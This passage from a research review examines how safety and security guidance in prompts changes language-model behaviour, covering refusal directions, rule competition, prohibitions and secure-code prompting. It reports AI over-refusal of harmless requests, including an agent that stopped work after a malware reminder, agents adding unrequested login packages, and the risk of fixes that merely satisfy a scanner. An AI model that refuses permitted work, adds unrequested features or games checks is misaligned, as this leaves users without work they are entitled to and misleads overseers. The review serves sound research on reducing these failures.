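3. They reduced these lists to points on a plane with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.
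4. They sampled 20 responses to each question and fitted a boundary between refused and answered questions. The *refusal direction* runs at right angles to this boundary, towards more refusals.

Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt. Adding safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually partly along the refusal direction, but did not noticeably separate them further. With its default safety prompt, Llama 2 refused 21% of the harmless questions, up from 4% without a prompt. With the same prompt, Orca 2 answered 2% of the harmful questions, down from 54%, and refused 4% of the harmless ones, up from none.

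Adding the prompts clearly caused both the movement and the refusals, but the plot alone does not show that the movement caused the refusals. Zheng and colleagues' prompt optimisation is a better test. They replaced the words of a safety prompt with adjustable lists of numbers and trained these to minimise

$$L = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

Here Δ is how much further a question moves along the refusal direction than it did with the original prompt, and σ converts Δ to a value between 0 and 1. The label l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, so training pushes harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Two further terms keep the two groups distinct and limit other changes to the model's internal state.

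| Average over eight models | Default safety prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Harmless questions refused | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary answers preferred to those of an older model | 62.5% | 63.5% |

When the researchers left out the refusal term, the models answered 7.8% and 10.0% of the harmful requests, so most of the improvement came from controlling that movement. The improvement in both kinds of error also shows that a safety prompt doesn't have to move all requests the same way. But the researchers generated the harmless test questions the same way as the training questions and excluded any that GPT-3.5 refused. *The Safety Operator* tested similar methods on XSTest's harder safe requests and found more over-refusal. A developer also can't copy the solution in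 words, because the words closest to the optimised numbers were almost always those of the original prompt.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues changed models' internal state directly, without a safety prompt. For each of 13 chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average state for harmless instructions from the average state for harmful ones. Adding this difference at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Moving the internal state in this way is therefore enough to cause refusals, but the experiment doesn't show that every safety prompt moves it as far.

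Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Their directions differed considerably, and some were almost at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms. A model could therefore judge a request harmless and still refuse it.

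Safety training can also teach a model to refuse requests because of harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful parts of requests used in safety training and kept the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. A Llama 3 model refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and 71% afterwards. As the requests were reworded to be less like the originals, the refusal rate fell in steps to 45%.

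Changing the training data gave causal evidence that these associations matter. When Xue and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmful requests and answer about 22,000 general harmless ones, it refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they instead used 248 harmless examples based on the cleaned-up requests, it refused 1%. However, the model also failed to refuse 8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 1%. A system prompt that mentions weapons or malware might make an innocent request resemble the training examples that ended in refusal, but these experiments varied the user's request, not the system prompt.

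The first words of an answer can also affect the rest of it. Wang and colleagues, who made the "duck duck goose" edit, fixed the opening words of answers from a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Starting with "I'm sorry" made the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, while starting with "Okay," reduced refusals and led to more harmful answers. Safety guidance could therefore have a large effect just by making a model more likely to open with an apology, though the experiment does not show whether guidance does this.

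### Competition among instructions

If instructions compete, adding more should make a model less reliable at following each one and at doing the task itself. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Every prompt included the same five rules, which covered features such as the length, the first word and the closing sentence. The other rules required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and each figure below is the share of 160 essays that followed all of them.

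| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Some decline is inevitable, because more rules give a model more chances to break one. If Sonnet 5 followed each rule independently, its score for 10 rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would follow all 40 rules in 77% of essays and all 80 in 60%. It actually did so in 24% and 0%, so it followed each rule less reliably when it was given more of them. Even with 40 rules, though, the same calculation implies that it followed each one about 96% of the time.

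According to Eliav, two earlier studies found broader patterns that agree with this. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models with up to 500 rules and found that the strongest models stayed reliable up to some number of rules, then declined faster. Harada and colleagues (2025) also found a decline in tests with up to ten instructions.

The prompts were designed to differ only in the number of rules, so the evidence that more rules reduce compliance is causal, but it does not show why. Fitting many required words into an essay of fixed length is harder, whatever happens to the model's attention. All the rules also applied to the essay. A rule about database queries does not apply to a function that sorts a list, and may interfere much less. To measure that, an experimenter would keep ten applicable rules and add dozens that could not apply.

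Gemini 3.5 Flash's responses hint at how rules can displace the task. With 40 or more rules written as prose or a table, the responses often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's own check of the rules.

### Naming what is forbidden

Many security rules are prohibitions. Psychologists have found that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more, and some researchers suspect a similar effect in language models. If they are right, a model told "do not use X" would be more likely to use X than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

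Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this with 2,500 questions that each had a natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Qwen2.5 7B answered each question 16 times after an instruction not to use that word. It used the word anyway in 5% of answers when the word's original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A fitted curve describes the relationship:

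$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

Most violations occurred because the word already had a high probability without the ban (P₀), and the ban did not lower it enough.

The ban itself made the word more likely in about 16% of all questions: 27% of those where the model's single most likely answer broke the rule, and 13% of those where it did not. The results for unlikely words matter most here, because an irrelevant ban usually concerns something the model would not have done anyway. In the 1,004 questions where the word's original probability was below 0.2, the ban lowered it by an average of 0.02 in 942 and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the other 62. These changes roughly cancel out, so the ban had no benefit on average, and it caused a few large failures.

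Rana also replaced the model's late-layer state with the state from the same question without the ban. This raised the forbidden word's probability where the ban had worked and lowered it where the ban had failed, which is causal evidence that the late layers carry both effects. But no prompt mentioned the word without banning it, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the ban and how much from the mention. Rana also tested only one model.

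*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a rebound after "do not mention X" in most of the nine open models tested. The effect was minimal or reversed in GPT-OSS-20B. The main measure compares the forbidden word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text. Any recently mentioned word might become less likely over that stretch, so this measure does not show that the prohibition itself made the word more likely.

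Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared forbidding a concept with simply mentioning it. They trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's internal state. A forbidden concept was easier to detect than one the prompt never mentioned, but in the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, its signal at the last token was weaker than after an ordinary mention. On average, the model also attended slightly less to the forbidden words. These correlational measurements suggest that a ban partly cancels the effect of naming something rather than amplifying it.

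The effect may be stronger when a model has to keep checking its text against the forbidden content. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), models were given an answer and wrote out reasoning for it. Telling them not to reveal the answer tied their reasoning more closely to it, while giving them a plan to follow avoided this. The researchers attribute the difference to such checking, but they inferred this from the models' behaviour.

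### Matching explanations to harms

Presumed relevance best explains the added features. The login packages in applications without users are what one would expect from an agent that assumes every requirement has a purpose. They cannot be a rebound from a prohibition, because Andročec's paragraph mostly prescribed mechanisms. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents also generally followed the instructions in project rules files. This led to more testing, wider exploration and higher costs, but did not significantly change the number of tasks they completed.

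The wrong fixes probably have several causes. When a model follows a mistaken description of a real weakness, it treats the guidance as correct as well as relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo's extra vulnerabilities on SecurityEval are harder to explain. The lists it was given did not name the weakness that became more common, so naming that weakness cannot be the cause. Competition could be, but Yan and colleagues found little difference between one hint and ten in the models for which they varied the number.

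The number of instructions explains at most part of the lost function. In *SecPI*, a single general security instruction made o3 worse at programming problems. The model may have turned it into many checks, in which case presumed relevance and competition would both have contributed. In SusVibes, the agent worked with about seven warnings, fewer than the ten rules that recent models can usually follow, though its tasks were also far harder than writing an essay.

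The refusals on XSTest fit a shift towards refusal. It is less clear why the agent refused after the malware reminder, because it had already judged the code harmless. It may have reacted to the reminder's subject, or it may have obeyed a ban with no stated condition. Researchers could separate these causes by testing a reminder of the same form on a neutral subject, such as "Consider whether this file contains French text. You must refuse to improve the code." If agents stopped work equally often, the malware wording would not be the cause.

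A larger experiment could test all four explanations on one set of harmless coding tasks, changing one feature of the guidance at a time:

| Change to irrelevant guidance | Explanation under test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Add that software attaches the rules to every project, so some will not apply | Presumed relevance | Fewer unneeded packages and checks |
| Keep the form of each rule but replace its security terms with neutral ones | Shift towards refusal | Fewer refusals, with little change in other harms |
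| Increase the number of rules from 1 to 40 | Competition | More failed functional tests as the list grows |
| Turn each prohibition into a positive rule that does not name the forbidden construct | Naming what is forbidden | The forbidden construct appears less often |

Each version would need a control of equal length, since the sentence added in the first row is another instruction. With an open-weight model, the researchers could also measure movement along the refusal direction. If neutral wording reduced refusals without reducing that movement, the result would be evidence against the refusal-direction explanation.

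## Writing, selecting and testing guidance

If a model tends to treat every instruction as relevant, a developer can leave out rules that don't fit the task, state in each rule when it applies, or mention a flaw only after a scanner has found it. Researchers have directly measured the effects of selecting rules and of repairing flaws that a scanner has found, but the evidence for particular wordings is more indirect.

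### Selecting guidance by file or by task

Claude Code's path-limited rules are the simplest form of selection. A team can attach its database query rules to the folder that holds the database code, so an agent that only edits a sorting function never reads them. Developers can also see in advance which rules will load. But a path is only a rough sign of risk. A rule attached to every Python file loads in almost every task in a Python project. An agent that creates an upload page without opening an existing one may never load the rules on uploads.

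Retrieval selects guidance by the content of the task. For *Retrieve, Refine, or Both?*, Tony, Iannone and Scandariato wrote a library of 320 guidelines based on the CWE catalogue and CodeQL's recommendations. Each guideline has a precondition. For example, the rule to check the content and metadata of uploaded files applies only if the code handles file uploads or transfers.

For each task, software turned the request and every guideline into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that tend to point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. It scored each guideline g against the task t by cosine similarity:

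$$\cos(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{g}) = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}$$

The ten highest-scoring guidelines went into the prompt, even if some of them matched poorly.

Tony and colleagues compared this with self-critique, in which a model writes a program, then twice reviews it for security problems and rewrites it. They gave 221 Python tasks to GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V2.5. Every prompt, including the plain one, asked for secure code. One researcher checked that the programs were complete and did what the task required. The table shows totals across the three models.

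| Method | Valid programs, of 663 | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 646 | 325 (50%) | 284 (44%) | 10 | 122 |
| Retrieved guidelines | 651 | 214 (33%) | 175 (27%) | 11 | 453 |
| Self-critique | 621 | 223 (36%) | 122 (20%) | 61 | 9,561 |
| Both | 624 | 182 (29%) | 95 (15%) | 70 | 10,204 |

Retrieval cut the number of flagged programs by more than a third and added less than two seconds per task. It did not reduce the number of valid programs, although a person reading code will miss some errors that tests would catch. Self-critique did better by CodeQL's count but used about 21 times as many tokens as retrieval. It also produced 25 fewer valid programs than the plain request, probably because repeated rewriting drew the code away from the original task.

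Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, retrieved lessons from real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Their system, CodeGuarder, works in four steps:

1. A model splits the request into sub-tasks, such as allocating memory and copying a string.
2. For each sub-task, software retrieves the two entries whose code did the most similar job.
3. It gives each entry a weight according to how often language models produce that kind of flaw. Null pointer errors get 0.40, for example, because they made up 40% of the flaws in an earlier study.
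4. It keeps the five sub-tasks with the highest total weight and adds them to the prompt with their entries.

Across four models and four programming languages, the average share of secure programs rose from 60.8% to 73.1%, a relative improvement of 20%.

They also ran CodeGuarder on two sets of ordinary programming problems, where advice about memory errors or injection attacks is mostly irrelevant. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points for every model on both sets. Selected guidance may therefore be less disruptive than the general instruction in *SecPI*, which lowered scores on such problems. However, CodeGuarder's prompt also contains a list of sub-tasks, which is a plan for the program and could improve the code enough to hide a loss caused by the security entries. Testing a version with the sub-tasks but no security entries would show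 whether this happens.

### When retrieval picks wrongly

On average, 6.6 of the ten guidelines that Tony and colleagues retrieved were relevant to what the code had to do. A guideline about running uploaded files with minimal privileges, for instance, would be irrelevant to a task that opened a file. The irrelevant guidelines did not visibly reduce the number of valid programs.

Gaps in the library did more obvious damage. Browsers send a cookie over unencrypted connections unless the program sets its Secure flag. The library contained other rules about cookies but none about this flag. CodeQL never reported a missing Secure flag in GPT-4's code with the plain request, but reported it 13 times with retrieved guidelines. In many of these cases, the code correctly set a different cookie flag that the guidelines mentioned.

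The table groups the more common findings by whether the library covered the weakness, again added up across the three models.

| Findings | Plain request | Retrieved guidelines | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, covered weaknesses | 348 | 134 | 131 |
| CodeQL, other weaknesses | 74 | 115 | 45 |
| Bandit, covered weaknesses | 445 | 209 | 239 |
| Bandit, other weaknesses | 77 | 111 | 161 |

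With retrieval, the scanners found far fewer of the weaknesses covered by the library, but findings for other weaknesses rose by 44% in Bandit and 55% in CodeQL. A single type of weakness accounts for most of the fall in each scanner's count, so the library did not help equally with everything it covered. The rise could mean that specific rules drew the models' attention away from other risks, but the programs also became about 38% longer, which alone could explain most of it.

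Retrieval based only on the request can also miss a rule in the library, because it cannot detect a risk that first appears in the implementation. In a smaller test with GPT-4 and plain-language requests, many programs used Flask, which needs a secret key. The library had rules against writing secrets in source code, but the requests didn't mention credentials, so the search missed them. GPT-4 wrote placeholder keys into the code. With self-critique, it wrote code that read the keys from the environment instead.

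In Lin and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-V3, searching for security entries with the whole request instead of its sub-tasks lowered the share of secure programs from 76.4% to 68.6%, even though the number of entries stayed the same. The share was about 60% without any security entries, so searching with the whole request lost roughly half their benefit. Removing only the ranking by risk lowered the share to 74.1%.

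Library entries written for other programming languages still helped. In C#, JavaScript, PHP and Rust, which the library did not cover, the average share of secure programs rose from 55.4% to 64.0%. The gains varied, with DeepSeek-V3 improving by 15 points in C# and not at all in Rust.

Longer lists hurt CodeLlama, the weaker model, more than DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers increased the selection from five sub-tasks with two entries each to nine with three each, CodeLlama's share of secure programs fell from 69.7% to 66.4%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 76.4% to 75.0%.

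None of these tests inserted deliberately wrong entries. The best evidence on that remains the BRACE experiment with random weaknesses.

### Stating conditions and outcomes

Even good selection lets some irrelevant rules through, so it makes sense for each rule to state when it applies. Tony and colleagues told the models in their prompt to follow a guideline only if the task met its precondition. This may be why three or four irrelevant guidelines per task did so little harm, but the researchers did not test the same guidelines without preconditions.

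The experiments with stored user preferences provide more direct evidence. Instructing the models to apply only suitable preferences reduced the use of unsuitable ones in all four models. In the arithmetic experiments, telling models they could ignore irrelevant information recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. A condition attached to a particular rule may work better than a general disclaimer because it specifies what the model should check.

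Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, deleted one phrase or clause at a time from 150 programming requests. Three open-weight models then wrote 40,230 programs in C, Java and Python from the original and altered requests. Insecure code was more common when the deleted words expressed a guard or a qualification, or tied a concept to the thing it described. This suggests that such words matter for security, but the researchers altered the request itself, not separate guidance, and deleting a condition can change what the program is supposed to do.

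A rule can also describe the result it is meant to achieve, without prescribing a mechanism. A list of mechanisms invites an agent to build each one, as Andročec's agents did when they added login and session packages to applications without users. These examples show how a developer could rewrite such rules:

| Mechanism or bare ban | Condition and outcome |
|---|---|
| Hash passwords with bcrypt. | If the application stores passwords, someone who copies the database must not be able to recover them easily. |
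| Delete every `../` from file names. | If a path contains user input, the code must not reach files outside the intended folder. |
| Protect forms with a session token. | If a form changes data for a logged-in user, another website must not be able to submit it on that user's behalf. |
| You must refuse to improve the code. | If the file is malicious, do not improve it. If it is not, carry on with the requested edit. |

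Two cases from the repair and retrieval experiments show why the outcome matters. In the first, a program unpacked an archive into a folder, but a malicious archive could write files outside it. After a short scanner message, the model tidied the paths and removed leading slashes, but an attacker could still use `../` to get out of the folder. After an explanation of the attack and how to prevent it, the model checked that every file would stay inside. In the second case, the retrieved guidelines were to check any input used in a system command. The models added some checks but kept the command, which Bandit continued to flag. With self-critique, they sometimes replaced the command with a built-in Python function, which removed the need for the check.

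A rule that states only the outcome may not be enough for a weaker model, which may add checks that have no effect, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. The rule may also need to give such a model an approved method. Directive hints helped slightly more than bare names on two of Yan and colleagues' benchmarks. Where possible, the rule can point to a library the project already uses. An agent then has less reason to add another package, and the team can change the library without rewriting every rule.

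OpenSSF's August 2025 guide recommends instructions that are "concise, specific, and actionable". It explains that irrelevant parts can lead a model to defend against attacks that cannot happen. Andročec's later experiment supports at least the guide's prediction that such parts can lead to extra code.

The guide's own sample shows how hard this advice is to follow. Some of its rules are conditional, such as dropping privileges if the program runs as a service, or using particular functions in C and C++. Others apply to everything, including the instruction to list all software components. The sample also tells the model to avoid obscure dependencies when a standard library or well-known package would do. This could limit one side effect of a long checklist, although it doesn't tell the model to leave out unrequested features.

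OpenSSF's guide does not generally recommend telling a model to act as a security expert, because some experiments found that this made no improvement or gave worse results. Like the rest of the guide, this advice could change with further experiments.

### Automatic optimisation

A developer can also use software to search for an effective prompt. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this in three stages for ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

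1. **Finding failures.** A model wrote ordinary Python requests related to 25 common weaknesses, without mentioning any vulnerability. The model under test answered them, and the researchers kept requests that led to code flagged by Semgrep, a static analysis tool. They set aside half of these 500 requests for the final test.
2. **Adding variety.** A model repeatedly rewrote the remaining requests into related but different tasks, producing a set of 80,000.
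3. **Rewriting the system prompt.** The model under test wrote code with a generic system prompt. GPT-5.4 read Semgrep's findings, including the line numbers, and proposed changes to the prompt. Over several rounds, the software kept the versions that led to the fewest flagged programs.

The second stage uses a method called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which moves through possible requests one step at a time. If x is the current request and x′ a rewritten version, the software accepts the new one with probability

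$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(x')}{p_{\text{fail}}(x)}\right),$$

where p_fail is the estimated chance that the request leads to flagged code. Suppose the current request fails 40% of the time. A version that fails 60% of the time always replaces it, while one that fails 20% of the time does so half the time. The search therefore favours requests that cause failures without getting stuck on small variations of one example. The estimates are rough, because the researchers stopped sampling once a request's failure rate had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

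*Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives the shares of flagged programs among those that passed their functional tests:

| Model | Handwritten security prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.1% | 15.6% |
| Average of all models tested | 20.1% | 11.8% |

Einstein and colleagues report relative reductions of up to 48%, with test results essentially unchanged or slightly better. The requests were chosen because they had already caused failures, so the starting rates are higher than in ordinary work.

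The comparison may also overstate the optimised prompt's advantage. One handwritten prompt specified "production code", with disabling debugging traces as the only example. Semgrep both guided the search and graded the result, so the search could have found a prompt that helps models avoid patterns Semgrep recognises without making the code equally safe against attacks. A model wrote the functional tests, and the coding models could read them before answering.

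The score that guided the search counted only security findings, so it did not penalise an unnecessary package, an unrequested feature or a failed functional test. Every starting request had also produced insecure code, so the optimiser worked mainly on tasks where security advice was useful. Adding harmless tasks to the search, and penalising changes they did not need, would steer it towards limiting the advice.

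There is some evidence that the optimised prompts also work on ordinary tasks. The researchers tested them on 203 tasks that were taken from real coding sessions and not used in the search. In the original sessions, 72% of these tasks had no Semgrep findings in the changed files. The share of programs that both passed the tests and had no findings still rose, by up to 13.5%, with the clearest gains in the stronger GPT models. This makes a large general loss of function unlikely, but the researchers did not report separate results for tasks without a security risk or count added features.

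The optimised prompts helped with every weakness except code injection and missing authentication. The researchers suggest that fixing missing authentication requires design decisions beyond a single file.

The cost of searching for an optimised prompt is modest for a company that uses one model heavily. Einstein and colleagues give an average of $150 per model, based on 50 million tokens at $15 per million. Those figures come to $750, so the true cost may be higher than $150 unless many of the tokens were cheaper input tokens. A prompt optimised for one model may not work for another, so a company has to repeat the search when it changes models.

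### Reporting flaws after they appear

OpenSSF's sample ends by telling the model to run or simulate security scanners and revise the code until it passes. A simulated scan is the model's guess at what a scanner would find. If a developer runs a real scanner first, the model receives specific findings about existing code, which are much more likely to be relevant than predictions based on the request.

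In the second half of their study, Yan and colleagues tested this kind of repair on the same eight models and three benchmarks. CodeQL scanned each model's code, and the model received the findings with an instruction to fix them. There were three versions:

- *Direct feedback* contained CodeQL's short message and the position of the flaw.
- *Explained feedback* added GPT-4o's account of why the code was unsafe and how to correct it.
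- *Self-explained feedback* used an explanation written by the model that had to make the repair.

The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of programs with any vulnerability. It includes the earlier results for hints the models wrote before coding.

| Benchmark | Hints before coding | Direct feedback | Explained feedback | Self-explained feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | −3.4 | −3.8 | −5.1 | −3.8 |
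| SecurityEval | +1.2 | −6.3 | −7.8 | −3.0 |
| CyberSecEval | +1.1 | −7.6 | −7.0 | −6.4 |

Direct feedback did better than hints on all three benchmarks, clearly on two. Much of the benefit came from a few models. On SecurityEval, GPT-4o's rate fell from 41.3% to 13.2%, while five of the eight models showed no change. These five did remove some of the target weaknesses. StarCoder2, for example, removed the target weakness from a net seven programs, but the number of its programs with at least one flaw stayed the same.

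Yan and colleagues used CodeQL both to find the flaws and to check the repairs, so a model could pass by removing the pattern that CodeQL recognised, even if an attacker could still exploit the program. They also did not run functional tests to see whether the repairs broke the code.

Longer explanations helped on average on the first two benchmarks but not on CyberSecEval, where direct feedback lowered StarCoder2's target vulnerability rate by 10.9 points and explained feedback lowered it by only 4.0. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the reductions were 4.7 and 0.6 points. The explanations for CyberSecEval averaged about 300 words, and each program had more types of flaw to fix. The researchers suggest that weaker models carried out only some of the steps. But they had not checked the quality of GPT-4o's explanations on this benchmark, so poor explanations could also be the cause.

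A model's own explanation could be worse than none. With self-explained feedback, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's SecurityEval programs with any vulnerability rose from 40.5% to 51.4%. The share could not have risen if the model had rewritten only flagged programs, so it must also have changed some programs without findings. Sending back only flagged code would avoid this.

Repair can still introduce irrelevant guidance, because scanners also flag safe code and the model may add a useless check in response. Developers can reduce this problem by confirming serious findings before asking for a repair and rerunning the functional tests afterwards.

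Prevention and repair can also work together. In another experiment, Einstein and colleagues returned Semgrep's findings to the model until none remained or the model had made 36 further attempts. After a few attempts, the optimised system prompt left fewer tasks with findings than the other prompts did after 30. Each avoided flaw saves a scan and a rewrite, so the best point to add guidance depends partly on the resources those steps use.

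### A test with relevant and irrelevant tasks

Most of these evaluations used tasks chosen for their security risks, so they say little about the effect of the same guidance on ordinary tasks. A developer who wants to know whether a rule is worth including needs both kinds. For the rule on file paths in the invoice project, a basic test would have six combinations:

| Text added | Rule applies: return an invoice by file name | Rule does not apply: add up invoice amounts |
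|---|---|---|
| None | How often is the path unsafe? | How often is the code wrong? |
| The rule | Does the path become safer? | Do errors or extra checks appear? |
| Neutral text of equal length | Does added length affect security? | Does added length affect correctness? |

One invoice task of each kind would not be enough, so the developer needs many tasks that resemble real requests. The procedure is as follows:

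1. Decide which tasks the rule applies to before running any model. Two people should label them independently and discuss any disagreements.
2. Put the rule and the neutral text in the same position. The neutral text could describe the project's history, as long as it contains no instructions or security terms.
3. Run every task several times under each condition, with the same model version, settings and limits.
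4. Score security with attacks where possible, and use a different scanner from the one that helped to write the guidance.
5. Run functional tests with realistic inputs, and choose the inputs before seeing the results.
6. Compare each program with its specification to find added packages, unrequested features and changed requirements. Reviewers should not know which prompt produced the program.
7. Count refusals and abandoned tasks. For refusal rules, include harmful requests as well, so that d′ and c can separate better judgement from a greater readiness to refuse.
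8. Record tokens, time and the number of commands.

A short request to "write secure code" is a useful fourth condition to test. Newer models benefit greatly from that one sentence, so a long checklist has to improve on it to justify the extra length. Testing the rule without the clause that says when it applies would show whether that clause matters.

The developer should choose one main measure of benefit and one of harm in advance. With five independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The other measures can still reveal problems to test separately.

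Instructions need retesting on each new model, because it may follow the same sentence more literally than the previous model did, as Opus 4.7 may have done with the malware reminder.

### How many tasks a test needs

Small side effects require large tests. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of irrelevant tasks without guidance, and the developer wants to detect an increase to 13%. If two separate groups of tasks receive the two prompts, the number needed in each group is approximately

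$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.13, the calculation gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0900+0.1131)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770.$$

The test would need about 3,540 tasks altogether. Most benchmarks in this field have no more than a few hundred, so they can easily miss a three-point increase in errors.

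*Pairing*, which means giving the same tasks to the model with and without the guidance, can reduce the number. Tasks that succeed both times or fail both times do not affect the difference between the prompts. Only tasks whose outcome changes matter, and the number of tasks needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times s}{0.03^2},$$

where s is the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction.

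| Tasks broken by the guidance | Tasks fixed by it | Share that changes (s) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | 8.7% | 20.4% | 1,780 |
| 8.5% | 5.5% | 14% | 1,220 |
| 5% | 2% | 7% | 610 |

In every row, errors rise by three points. The first row assumes that a task's two outcomes are unrelated, so pairing saves no runs per condition. The second uses how often tasks switched between working and broken code in the SusVibes experiment. In the third, the developer needs 610 tasks and 1,220 runs, about a third as many runs as in the unpaired test.

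Repeating each task reduces the random switching that occurs even when the prompt stays the same. But ten runs of one task do not provide as much information as single runs of ten tasks. If m runs per task have a correlation of ρ, a sample of N runs gives about as precise an error rate as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. For 200 tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 runs are worth about 364. An analysis should therefore average the runs for each task first and then compare tasks.

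A small test can miss rare harms. If a model refuses none of 100 different harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At 3%, a service that receives a million such requests would refuse 30,000 of them.

### The case for broad guidance

Selecting guidance depends on someone recognising a risk in advance, whereas broad guidance may protect against risks nobody foresaw. The missing Secure flag shows how a narrow library can fail. Even random warnings helped in the BRACE experiment, and a one-sentence reminder helped most of the newer agents. These results support a broad reminder more than a long checklist, because one sentence can alert a model to security without naming dozens of mechanisms for it to build.

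A rule is worth applying to every task only if it prevents more harm than it causes. For example, a rule might fit 50 of every 1,000 tasks and prevent a serious flaw in 20% of them, but add an error to 3% of the other 950. It would prevent 10 flaws and add 28.5 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an average flaw does more than 2.85 times as much harm as an average error.

If selection keeps the rule in 90% of the tasks it fits and removes it from 80% of the others, the rule prevents 9 flaws and adds 5.7 errors. It is then worthwhile even if a flaw is somewhat less harmful than an error. Applying the rule everywhere would prevent one more flaw but add another 22.8 errors. That may still be better if the flaw could expose every customer's medical records and the extra errors would only cause tests to fail before release.

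Broad guidance is easiest to justify when a missed flaw would be severe or hard to reverse, later checks are unlikely to find it, and developers can easily detect and correct the guidance's side effects. One example is a payment service that agents update without human review. Broad guidance is harder to justify for an internal script that formats reports from trusted data, where even a small rise in errors or abandoned tasks could outweigh the protection.
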